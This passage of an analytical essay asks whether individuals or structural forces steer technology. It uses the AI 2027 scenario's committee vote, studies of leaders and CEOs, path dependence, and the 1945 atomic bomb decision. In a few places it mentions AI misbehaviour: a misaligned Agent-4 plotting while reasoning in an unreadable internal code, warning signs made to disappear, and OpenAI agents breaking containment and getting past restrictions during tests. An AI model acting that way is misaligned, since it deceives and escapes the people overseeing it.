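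In the fourth row, the committee seems equally likely to continue or stop to an outsider, but a single member almost never decides the result because the others nearly always move together. The result depends on whatever creates the pressure, such as a leak, an intelligence report on DeepCent or an opinion poll. Anyone who could change that pressure would take the chance of continuing from almost 100 percent to almost zero. The leaker and the protesters in *AI 2027* may therefore make more difference to the result than any of the ten people who vote.

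The last row shows that if every member has a veto, each one is about fifty times as likely to be decisive as under the six-vote rule. The committee in the slowdown ending may later adopt a rule like this, because changes to the document that sets out how OpenBrain's AI systems should behave come to require the full committee's sign-off. If that means every member must agree, a single cautious official could block a change that everyone else wanted.

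Persuading one of the six members who voted to continue would have changed the result, but replacing one might not have. If nine out of ten plausible appointees would have voted the same way, a replacement would have changed the result only one time in ten.

### Responsibility when nobody was decisive

If the committee had voted 10–0 to continue, any member could truthfully say that her vote had made no difference. If that excused her, it would excuse all ten, and nobody would be responsible for the decision.

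The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure that avoids this, based on how many other votes would have to change before one voter's vote decided the result. If that number is *k*, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch first, so each voter has 1/6. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies the measure to a 1001–0 vote, where each voter has 1/501.

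In the race ending, each of the six members who vote to continue has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote had been 10–0, four others would have had to switch before any member's vote became critical, so each would have had a degree of 1/5. In the other ending, each member who votes to slow down has a degree of only 1/2, because under the assumed rule they needed five votes and got six.

These numbers are not probabilities and don't add up to 1. The degrees for the six members in the race ending total 6, because each member alone could have prevented the result. The measure is for assigning credit or fault afterwards, not for estimating how much influence somebody could have expected to have. A member can have a degree of responsibility of 1 after a close vote even if, beforehand, such a close vote was very unlikely. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*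 (2016) reports that the measure captures, at least roughly, how people allocate responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what she knew. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

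Members of the Oversight Committee don't know whether Agent-4 is dangerous. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 20 percent chance that keeping it running will lead to disaster, and votes to continue anyway. If she expects a 6–4 result, her degree of blame for a disaster is 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. If she expects 10–0, it is 0.2 × 1/5, or 0.04. An executive who says "the others would have outvoted me" therefore has only a partial excuse.

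### What happened when national leaders died

No one can rerun the committee's vote with different members, but economists have found events that come close to replacing a leader at random. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied heads of government who died in office. Comparing growth under different leaders can confuse cause and effect, because a country in a recession may throw out its leader. But a death from a heart attack or a plane crash rarely has anything to do with the economy.

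"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) uses data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. It excludes 28 assassinations, because economic trouble might have provoked them, and 20 deaths with too little data. For each of the remaining 57, it compares average economic growth in the five years before and after the death, leaving out the year of the death.

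The changes in growth around these leaders' deaths had a variance 31 percent higher than was normal for the same countries. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This effect is large, because over a decade an economy growing at 3.5 percent a year expands by 41 percent, while one growing at 2 percent expands by 22 percent.

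In some cases, growth changed sharply after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. In Mozambique, growth averaged minus 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and 2.4 percent after he died in 1986. But in many of the 57 cases growth hardly changed, and on average it neither rose nor fell, because the deaths of good leaders offset those of bad ones.

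The effect came almost entirely from autocracies. Among autocrats, the estimate rose to 2.1 percentage points a year, and the effect was particularly strong where there were no political parties or no legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect when democratic leaders died.

This seems to support a common-sense rule that individuals matter more when fewer institutions can stop them. But the test can only detect changes that occur when one leader replaces another. As Jones and Olken point out, if successive leaders are alike, the test will show no effect even if leaders do affect growth. Democratic leaders may have little power over growth, or parties and voters may keep choosing similar people. In the latter case, a prime minister who behaved out of character could still have changed a great deal.

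A second objection is that the death itself could disrupt an economy, through a funeral, a power struggle and months of uncertainty, even if the old and new leaders were equally good. Jones and Olken tried to rule this out by starting the later period one or two years after the death, and the results generally held up. But Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found in simulations that such disruption could make the test seriously misleading.

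Berry and Fowler therefore shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of each term the same. If leaders matter, changes in growth should line up better with the real terms than with the shuffled ones, whereas growth that only drifts up and down by itself should fit the real order no better than a random one. They too found that national leaders affect growth, more so in autocracies.

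Other economists dispute that leaders matter more in autocracies than in democracies. *Leader Value Added*, by Easterly and Pennings, estimates how much every national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. Very few had a statistically significant effect, and those outside democracies were no more likely to have one. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a nearly useless guide to the leader's contribution. This doesn't contradict the finding that leaders matter overall, but it is a reason to be cautious about crediting or blaming a particular one.

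In a 2009 paper, Jones and Olken studied the assassinations they had left out. They compared successful and failed attempts on leaders' lives between 1875 and 2004, since a few centimetres often determine whether a bullet kills. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed. Killing democratic leaders had no similar effect on their countries' institutions. This is perhaps better evidence for the scenario writers than the results on growth, because it concerns who holds power afterwards.

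Neither study provides much evidence about catastrophes. The 2005 paper found no unusual changes in wars after leaders' deaths, but wars are so rare that 57 cases might not have been enough to reveal any.

### How much of a chief executive's record is luck?

The scenarios also feature company executives, for whom the evidence is weaker. In 2003, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar published a study of about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. If companies borrowed heavily or bought many rivals whenever a particular manager worked there, the economists attributed the pattern to that manager. They found that who the managers were helped to explain how companies invested, borrowed and organised themselves.

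But company boards choose their managers, so a board that already wants to expand may hire somebody known for expanding. The new manager then gets the credit for a decision the board had already made.

Other researchers have estimated how much of the variation in companies' profits depends on the chief executive. A 2014 paper by Donald Hambrick and Timothy Quigley, excerpted in Eagle Talon Partners' *The CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, put the figure at about 38 percent for return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns), which would make the chief executive extremely important.

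Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that estimates of the CEO effect include a great deal of luck. He used data on the 1,500 largest American companies from 1993 to 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). He concluded that chance could account for more than 70 percent of the measured effect, because most chief executives don't stay long enough for good and bad luck to cancel out (Fierce Healthcare, *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says*).

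Suppose chief executives make no difference and every company's profits vary at random. If each chief executive serves four years, some will have four good years by luck. A researcher who credits each one with the company's average profit during their term will find that chief executives "explain" about a quarter of the variation in profits. With ten-year terms, the figure falls to about a tenth.

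Researchers can subtract the share that chance would produce, but they first have to decide how chance works. If one lucky year tends to lead to another, a short run of good results is even weaker evidence about the person in charge. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, reproduced Fitza's results but argued that his method greatly overstated the role of luck, and they defended a much larger CEO effect using a different statistical model. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that their model didn't remove the problem and that the effect was still mostly luck under more realistic assumptions about chance.

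Using a shuffling test, Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance, which supports Fitza's side. Their simulations show that the test would often miss leaders who accounted for 5 percent of the variation in performance, but would reliably detect an effect of 15 percent in most settings. Their results therefore count against an effect as large as 38 percent, but a small one could easily exist.

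Researchers found the clearest effects of individual leaders among sports coaches. This may be because leagues match fairly equal teams against each other, so a slightly better coach can turn a narrow defeat into a win. American state governors affected public spending and crime but not their states' overall prosperity, which depends on much that a governor can't control.

Studies of profits are limited evidence on this question, because someone can have no measurable effect on a company's average results over ten years and still make one decision that matters enormously. The heads of AI companies might be interchangeable as managers but differ in how they would respond to a memo like the one about Agent-4, and there are too few cases to test this.

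### When individuals matter most

The vote calculation and the studies of leaders suggest that one person makes the most difference when few others can stop her, when the opposing forces are nearly equal, and when nobody can undo the result. Some choices at a scenario's branch point meet these conditions more fully than others.

The Oversight Committee faces few outside checks, since Congress and the courts don't intervene in time, but its members check one another. In the slowdown ending, they let the whole committee see the records of everyone's conversations with the AI systems, so that nobody can secretly use the systems to plot against the rest. A president who can order a shutdown alone, as in the story of competing AIs, has much more influence than any one committee member. In real companies, a founder with most of the votes is in a similar position, although competitors limit what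 a pause would achieve.

It is less clear that the forces are balanced. The 6–4 votes in *AI 2027* are no evidence that a real vote would be close, since the scenario needed two plausible endings. The leaders of rival companies all face much the same competition, so replacing one would probably change little in a decision about a long pause. A leader's personal caution probably matters more in a decision about a short one.

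The strongest reason to think an individual could matter is that some decisions can't be reversed. A bad economic policy can end with the leader who introduced it, as China's did after Mao. In the race ending, humans lose the ability to correct the committee's mistake within a few months. But the vote isn't quite final, because the safety staff keep looking for ways to catch Agent-4 and the President could still accept China's offer of a treaty.

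One member's influence on the outcome is the chance that her vote decides the result, multiplied by the difference the result makes. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 70 percent if the committee continues and 30 percent if it stops. If her vote has a 25 percent chance of deciding the result, voting to stop reduces the risk of extinction by about 10 percentage points. With a 0.7 percent chance of deciding it, her vote reduces the risk by about 0.3 points.

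With eight billion people alive, 0.3 percentage points is still equivalent to saving about 24 million lives on average, so she has good reason to vote carefully. But someone trying to explain why the committee continued would learn much more by studying what made each member 90 percent likely to vote that way than by studying any one member.

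## What steers a technology when no one person does?

The pressures on the committee in *AI 2027* build up before its members vote. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied similar pressures in older technologies. Their explanations are structural, meaning they rely on incentives, institutions, resources or technical conditions rather than individual choices.

Structural explanations don't have to be deterministic. Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Most of the scholars who developed the structural accounts rejected this view, and some of their best cases include a small group of people whose choice mattered greatly, often long before anyone noticed.

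### Inventors with understudies

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office. Such coincidences are common. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

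In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples (made independently by more than one person) and that the ones made only once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing about his work, so his genius can't have been necessary for them. Merton (1963) also noticed that scholars had repeatedly pointed out the pattern of multiple discovery over a century and a half.

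One weakness in the evidence is that nobody can list the inventions that failed to appear because the right person died young. *Progression of the Inevitable* concedes that proving inevitability would require rerunning history. The count also depends on how loosely one describes an invention. The same essay cites a list of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, but Edison also built the generators, cables and meters that made a bulb worth buying.

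AI had a case of multiple discovery in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar capabilities within weeks of each other. A scenario in which one company refuses to build a dangerous system should therefore include the researchers elsewhere who would build it some months later. But a company's managers can still affect the outcome even if someone else would have made the same invention. Another company would probably have built a system like Agent-4, for example, but its managers might have listened to their safety team.

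### What a bicycle is for

The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, called the Ordinary, was fast and easy to fall off. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the bicycle to argue that a technology's design depends on what different groups think it is for. A relevant social group is a set of people who give an object the same meaning. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. The athletes found the risk exciting while others thought the machine unsafe, so these groups wanted different improvements.

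The argument over design ends in what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when the groups stop seeing a problem. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Few people liked it, and racing cyclists didn't care about vibration. But the tyre turned out to be faster, which won the racers over, so it solved a different problem from the one Dunlop had in mind. Closure can also be rhetorical, when a manufacturer just advertises that its bicycle is now safe and enough people believe it.

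The political theorist Langdon Winner criticised this approach in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993) for explaining why a design wins while almost ignoring how it then affects people's lives. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant, since people whom a technology will affect may have no voice in its design, perhaps because others kept them out. *The Social Construction of Technology* raises the related structural objection that some groups have more power than others to get their interpretation accepted.

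The quick fixes in *AI 2027*'s race ending are a good example of rhetorical closure. OpenBrain makes the warning signs disappear and its leaders treat the problem as solved, but Agent-4 remains misaligned. Only the company and the officials on the committee take part in this. A social shaping account would also include people who use or refuse AI at work and at home, such as the Hollywood writers who won limits on its use after their 2023 strike. Winner would add people who never get to refuse it, such as a foreign worker whose employer replaces her with OpenBrain's product.

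Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of AI scenarios. He argues that people interpret a new technology, organise around their interpretations and provoke others to organise against them, and that these reactions can redirect or reverse its spread. He is criticising stories of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit, and thinks the US–China race in *AI 2027* may be closer to reality. His objection still partly applies to *AI 2027*, because its people march and answer pollsters but hardly ever bargain over how employers may use the technology.

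### How a power grid gathers momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes studied how electricity companies grew in Chicago, Berlin and London. A power station has to be large enough for the busiest hour, so it stands partly idle the rest of the time. Suppose offices need 100 megawatts during the day and homes need 100 in the evening. Two companies serving them separately need 200 megawatts of capacity in total, but one company serving both needs only 100. A bigger system with more varied customers can therefore usually supply electricity more cheaply.

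A growing system also gathers people and institutions that depend on it, including engineers with careers in it, banks that have lent to it and regulators who know its rules. *Momentum* adds that companies often buy up their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions, which protects the system from outside disruption. Hughes called the resulting resistance to changing direction "technological momentum". He did not think the technology drove itself, because social pulls and constraints, as well as technical possibilities, shaped its course (*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, 2020). In London, for example, local politics protected dozens of small electricity companies long after Chicago had combined its own.

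Momentum is hard to measure in advance. A historian can say that any system that continued had momentum and any that stopped had too little, which explains nothing. Hughes accepted that crises, accidents and changes of mind can redirect even a mature system. In 1978, for example, Congress made American utilities buy electricity from certain independent producers, which helped end the utilities' control of generation. Momentum is a more useful idea when a writer names a system's commitments and says what it would take to break them.

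For AI, those commitments are large. Anthropic, for example, would still owe rent for SpaceX's data centre if it paused its research. The political economist Susan Strange called power over such conditions structural power, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to the financing, infrastructure and rules of AI. It warns that institutions may be unable to intervene until dependencies and risks are already locked in. A scenario based on this account would include lenders, data centre owners, electricity suppliers and large customers. Jedlička suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI could form a political bloc to defend it, but finds it equally plausible that people who lose their jobs to it would organise against it.

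Momentum explains some choices in *AI 2027* better than others. The safety team wants OpenBrain to go back to Agent-3, which could run in the same data centres for the same customers. Sunk costs are therefore a weak reason to prefer Agent-4, though they would make a full shutdown painful.

A company's habits may steer a technology when no one person does. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three earlier technological disasters to argue that organisations can drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle, where engineers came to accept damage to the seals because earlier flights had survived it. In the political scientist Graham Allison's models of government, such routines can also produce decisions that no leader planned.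 If OpenBrain had excused small lies by Agent-2 and Agent-3, excusing a larger one by Agent-4 would seem normal. The people who approved the earlier exceptions would then be important characters.

### Five buyers ahead

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on early, sometimes small, events whose effects become hard to reverse. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard layout. The layout dates from typewriters of the 1870s, whose metal arms jammed when neighbouring ones struck in quick succession. Later machines removed this problem, but by then typists had learned QWERTY. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that employers used. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on the wrong standard.

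Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned this into a general model in which two technologies compete and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes a version in which buyers arrive one at a time and are equally likely to be either of two types, each with its own natural preference.

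Suppose half of buyers value technology A at 10 points and B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each purchase of a technology adds half a point to its value for later buyers. At first, people buy the one they like. But once A is five buyers ahead, it has gained 2.5 points more than B, so every later buyer chooses A, even those who would otherwise prefer B. From an even start, it takes 25 buyers on average for one technology to get five ahead, and both are equally likely to win. If somebody gives A a lead of three at the start, A wins 80 percent of the time.

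The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose that each purchase of B adds 0.6 points to its value, while each purchase of A adds only 0.5, and that the first five buyers happen to prefer A. After 100 buyers, A is worth 58 or 60 points, depending on the buyer. B would have been worth 68 or 70 if they had all bought it, but nobody has, so it is still worth 8 or 10. A government would now have to add more than 48 points to B's value to persuade even a buyer who likes B. It could have persuaded the first buyer by adding just over two.

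Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, challenged the standard case, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. The ergonomic studies they cite gave Dvorak an advantage of only about 2 to 6 percent. A gain that small may not justify retraining, so staying with QWERTY could be sensible. *Reason* magazine's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future but disputes the much stronger claim that markets get stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate. Supporting that claim requires showing that the benefits of the alternative exceed the cost of switching.

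Few people have shown path dependence in AI, where the alternatives mostly don't exist yet. Jedlička suggests that early choices about training data, safety rules and whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. He mentions that Musk presented xAI's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke", an owner's preference that might influence later versions. He also notes that a legislature can set the path, as the British Parliament did when its Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over how far apart the rails of a track should be. A scenario that accounted for path dependence would therefore include people from earlier years, among them legislators who acted before the standard had settled and engineers who didn't know they were setting one.

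### A submarine's reactor on dry land

Most of the world's nuclear power stations cool their reactors with ordinary water, or "light water". But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traces light water's success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily.

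Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme. When the government wanted a civilian power station during the Cold War, the fastest way was to have his team adapt a naval light-water design. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how the team broke ground at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, within months and had the plant running in less than four years. Milton Shaw, who led the work, became director of the government's reactor development division in 1964. By the time other reactor types were ready for the market, light-water reactors were entrenched.

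In Arthur's model, the Navy is a customer who buys the first few units of A for reasons unrelated to the other buyers. Rickover needed a reactor that fitted in a submarine and wasn't trying to choose the world's power stations, but his counterfactual pivotality over civilian nuclear power was high in the 1950s. An electricity executive who ordered a light-water reactor in 1970 was proximately pivotal for one plant but made almost no difference to which technology won.

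*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) connects the case to Hughes's momentum and claims that light water blocked safer and cheaper designs. The second claim is harder to establish because the rival designs never got as much development. Britain did build many gas-cooled reactors, but after years of delays and high costs it chose a light-water design for its next station. The early lead mattered, but light water may also have had real advantages.

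*AI 2027* contains a choice similar to Rickover's, though the story doesn't branch there. In March 2027, seven months before the vote, OpenBrain lets its AI systems think and remember in an internal code that people can't read, because this makes them more capable. It also makes Agent-4's plotting much harder to detect. In the slowdown ending, the company has to return to systems that reason in English. If the story branched in March, research managers and the engineers who advise them would make the decision, and it would look like a routine choice to improve performance.

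### When the careless grow fastest

The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) how competition could make technology look as if it had a will of its own. Armies and economies that adopt effective technologies tend to defeat or outgrow their rivals, or their rivals copy them. Dafoe argued that both determinists and their opponents can be right, depending largely on the scale they study. Cyclists and manufacturers strongly influenced the tyres of the 1890s, but over several centuries, military and economic rivalry leaves societies with fewer options.

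Selection can change an industry even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose that, of ten companies of equal size, nine stop to test each new system and grow by 50 percent a year, while the tenth skips the tests and doubles in size every year. After ten years, the company that skips tests has about two-thirds of the industry. All ten companies still behave as they did at the beginning, though an observer might conclude that executives had become more reckless.

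Japan is a common historical example of military pressure steering a technology. After the Tokugawa rulers ended its civil wars and restricted foreign contact, gunmaking declined for about two centuries. The arrival of American warships in 1853 made this decline dangerous, and Japan soon began buying and building modern weapons. Its isolation had allowed it to let gunmaking decline for much longer than a country with armed neighbours could have.

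The main objection is that selection needs time, several competitors and a clear advantage for the reckless. Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969 without obvious military loss, although the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Five American AI developers competing for a few years are a small sample for natural selection. Their managers can also talk to one another, see the danger coming and ask for common rules, as some did in 2026.

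Still, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared competitors, as this account predicts. A scenario based on competition would give more scenes to the investors and customers who reward the fastest company, and to the rivals who set the pace. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent sets the pace mostly offstage. The account also explains why the President closes the rival American projects in the slowdown ending. With fewer competitors, the committee can be more careful, but it is also much harder to stop.

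### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known structural alternative to *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it, and that adoption will be slow even if the technology improves quickly. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

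Narayanan's slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* divide technological change into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. He compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Inventing a better motor would not have sped up this reorganisation much.

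In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, which gives individuals, organisations and policymakers many points at which to intervene. This view would change the cast of most scenarios. If OpenBrain, the fictional AI company in *AI 2027*, offered a system that could prescribe drugs, a medical regulator would have to allow it, an insurer would have to cover its mistakes, hospitals would have to buy it and doctors would have to trust it. Any of them could delay it or demand changes, but none of them has a scene in *AI 2027*.

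Narayanan and Kapoor don't write scenarios themselves. When Kokotajlo's group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025. They think dated stories make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They say Kokotajlo's 2021 story was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, which he conceded. That record is a reason to trust *AI 2027* less on Congress, the public and employers than on the speed of AI research.

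*AI is not normal technology* replies that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but this doesn't show that AI will stay like earlier technologies. Scott Alexander thinks the dispute depends on whether AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as laws, slow organisations and the need for real-world testing.

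The Hugging Face break-in is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because OpenAI's models did the damage during an internal test, before any customer, regulator or insurer had a chance to object. They could answer that containment failed, and they do think people can control AI systems without first aligning them. But they wrote that this didn't seem particularly hard, and in September 2026 another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions after the company had tightened them. OpenAI stopped that run, though, so nobody had permanently lost control.

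In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025), who come from both sides of the debate, agree that until strong AGI arrives, AI will work mainly as a normal, tool-like technology, and that high benchmark scores don't mean that it can automate real work. They disagree about how soon that period will end, and whether it will. If it lasts 20 years, hospitals, unions, courts and several Congresses will have time to affect what AI becomes, whereas in *AI 2027* they have about two years.

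## Was the atomic bombing of Japan one president's decision?

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. Many people learn that President Harry Truman had to choose between using the bomb and invading Japan, which would have killed a great many people, and that he chose the bomb. This account resembles a branch point in a scenario, where hundreds of thousands of lives depend on one person's decision. But historians can check it against diaries, minutes and orders, which nobody can do for the vote on Agent-4.

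### How the decision got its story

The most influential account came from Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, published in *Harper's Magazine* (Stimson, 1947). He wrote that Japan still had about five million men under arms in July 1945. American forces planned to land on the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November and on the main island the following spring, and he had heard that the campaign might cause over a million American casualties. His advisers considered giving Japan a detailed warning or demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. They rejected both, partly because a dud would have done great harm and they had no bombs to waste. Truman sent Japan an ultimatum from the Potsdam conference on 26 July, but Japan's premier dismissed it. Stimson concluded that using the bomb was "our least abhorrent choice".

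According to History News Network, the idea for Stimson's article came from James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had helped run the bomb project and wanted to calm growing public unease. McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, helped edit the draft.

The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the story of Truman deciding alone to use the bomb was fabricated after the war. He estimates that 80 percent of his students arrive knowing the story. He also says the generals' estimates that reached Truman put American casualties from an invasion in the tens of thousands, and that the planners intended to both bomb and invade rather than choose between the two.

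Stimson's own article supports Wellerstein on one important point. Stimson wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the President or any other responsible official suggest that the country should not use atomic energy in war. If nobody suggested this, officials can't have weighed it as an option. The alternatives his advisers discussed were ways of introducing the bomb to Japan.

Readers didn't agree on who had decided. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice*, a 1947 news report on the article, read it as an admission by Stimson that he was more responsible than anyone else. Truman had already claimed the decision for himself in a speech he wrote for a journalists' dinner in December 1945. Tolstoy had noticed a similar disagreement about Napoleon's wars.

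### From a laboratory to a list of cities

President Franklin Roosevelt approved full production of the bomb in June 1942 by scrawling "OK" on the cover letter of a report by Conant and Vannevar Bush, his chief science adviser. Wellerstein notes in a Nuclear Secrecy Blog post on Roosevelt that the two advisers did not explain whether they meant the weapon to deter Germany, destroy a target or serve as a demonstration. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against the Japanese, but no record of such consideration survives.

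Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 without telling Truman, his vice-president, about the project. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April. According to Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, it lasted no more than 45 minutes and included a 23-page report from Groves. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. Stimson also brought a three-page memorandum warning that one bomb could destroy a whole city and that the weapon might one day destroy civilisation.

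By then the engineers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had largely settled what it would be good for by building it to flatten light buildings such as houses. Malloy (2009) reports in *Four Days in May* that by December 1944 the head of the laboratory's ordnance division thought the only question left was which Japanese city to destroy first.

A Target Committee of laboratory staff and air force officers drew up a list of target cities. On 27 April it decided to look for urban areas at least three miles across, and gave Tokyo a low rating because so much of it had already burned down. In May it rejected isolated military targets because a crew might miss them. On 28 May it chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It recommended aiming at the centre of the chosen city and ignoring the factories, which were mostly on the outskirts.

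A second group, the Interim Committee, advised on atomic policy more generally. Stimson chaired the eight-member committee, which included Conant, Bush and James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative. At lunch during its 31 May meeting with four of the project's physicists, somebody suggested a harmless demonstration of the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, and Groves replied that only an attack on real buildings would show what the bomb could do. That afternoon Conant suggested targeting a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and the group agreed to do so without warning Japan.

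Groves knew that the Target Committee had decided to aim at city centres rather than factories, but he did not correct Conant or Stimson. Stimson took the Interim Committee's recommendations to Truman on 6 June. Ralph Bard, the committee's navy representative, later changed his mind about using the bomb without warning.

Two days before the lunch, Stimson had missed a chance to connect the bomb to the terms of surrender. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, wanted to tell Japan that it could keep its emperor. Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines, and asked Grew to consult Stimson and the military leaders. They met on 29 May. Stimson agreed with Grew in principle but asked for a delay. He explained in his diary that the bomb governed the whole situation, and that some people in the room weren't allowed to know about it.

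Malloy thinks this delay was very important. Over the next few weeks, American leaders approved recommendations on the bomb and plans for an invasion without agreeing on the minimum terms they would accept from Japan. Stimson proposed on 2 July that the ultimatum should allow the dynasty to continue, but the version Truman issued at Potsdam didn't mention the emperor.

### Kyoto, Nagasaki and the halt

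Stimson did overrule the planners once. On 30 May he asked Groves for the list of targets, and Groves tried to put him off, saying he wanted to show it first to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff. By Groves's account, Stimson answered that on this matter he was "the kingpin" and told him to send for it. Stimson, who had visited Kyoto in the 1920s, struck it off the list because it was Japan's cultural capital and because destroying it would damage America's standing after the war.

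He raised the matter with Truman again at Potsdam on 24 July, this time arguing that bombing Kyoto could push the Japanese towards the Soviet Union. Truman agreed emphatically. That day, the planners prepared a draft directive that listed only Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata (National Security Archive, 1945). Nagasaki was on the final list a day later.

General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall, who was at Potsdam, issued the final directive. Groves wrote it and Stimson approved it. Handy ordered the air force to drop the first bomb on one of the four cities as soon after about 3 August as the crew could see the target. In the *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945), he also ordered it to deliver additional bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Truman almost certainly discussed the directive beforehand, but Malloy stresses that Truman never signed this or any other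 order to use the bomb.

Historians have looked hard for the moment when Truman decided to use the bomb. The history site Not Even Past describes several of them latching onto a single memo. But the paperwork from those days can mislead. For example, in a telegram from the end of July in *Department of the Army Files*, Stimson urgently asked Truman to authorise the release of a statement, which was a press release about the bomb and not an order to use it.

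A crew destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Officers on Tinian, the Pacific island where the bombers were based, then brought the second mission forward because they expected bad weather. They didn't need Washington's approval, since Handy's order already covered the second bomb. On 9 August the crew flew to Kokura, couldn't see it through the haze and smoke, and bombed Nagasaki instead. Stimson later wrote that "We waited one day" after the second attack.

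On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall in a memorandum that another bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August, about a week ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was not to be released over Japan without "express authority from the President" (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*). That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible, and didn't like killing "all those kids".

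Breaking the decision into its parts shows how unevenly Truman took part in it.

| Question | Who settled it | Truman's part |
|---|---|---|
| Should the country produce bombs? (1942) | Roosevelt, on the advice of Bush and Conant | None; he was a senator |
| What kind of target suits the bomb? (1944–45) | Los Alamos engineers and the Target Committee | None |
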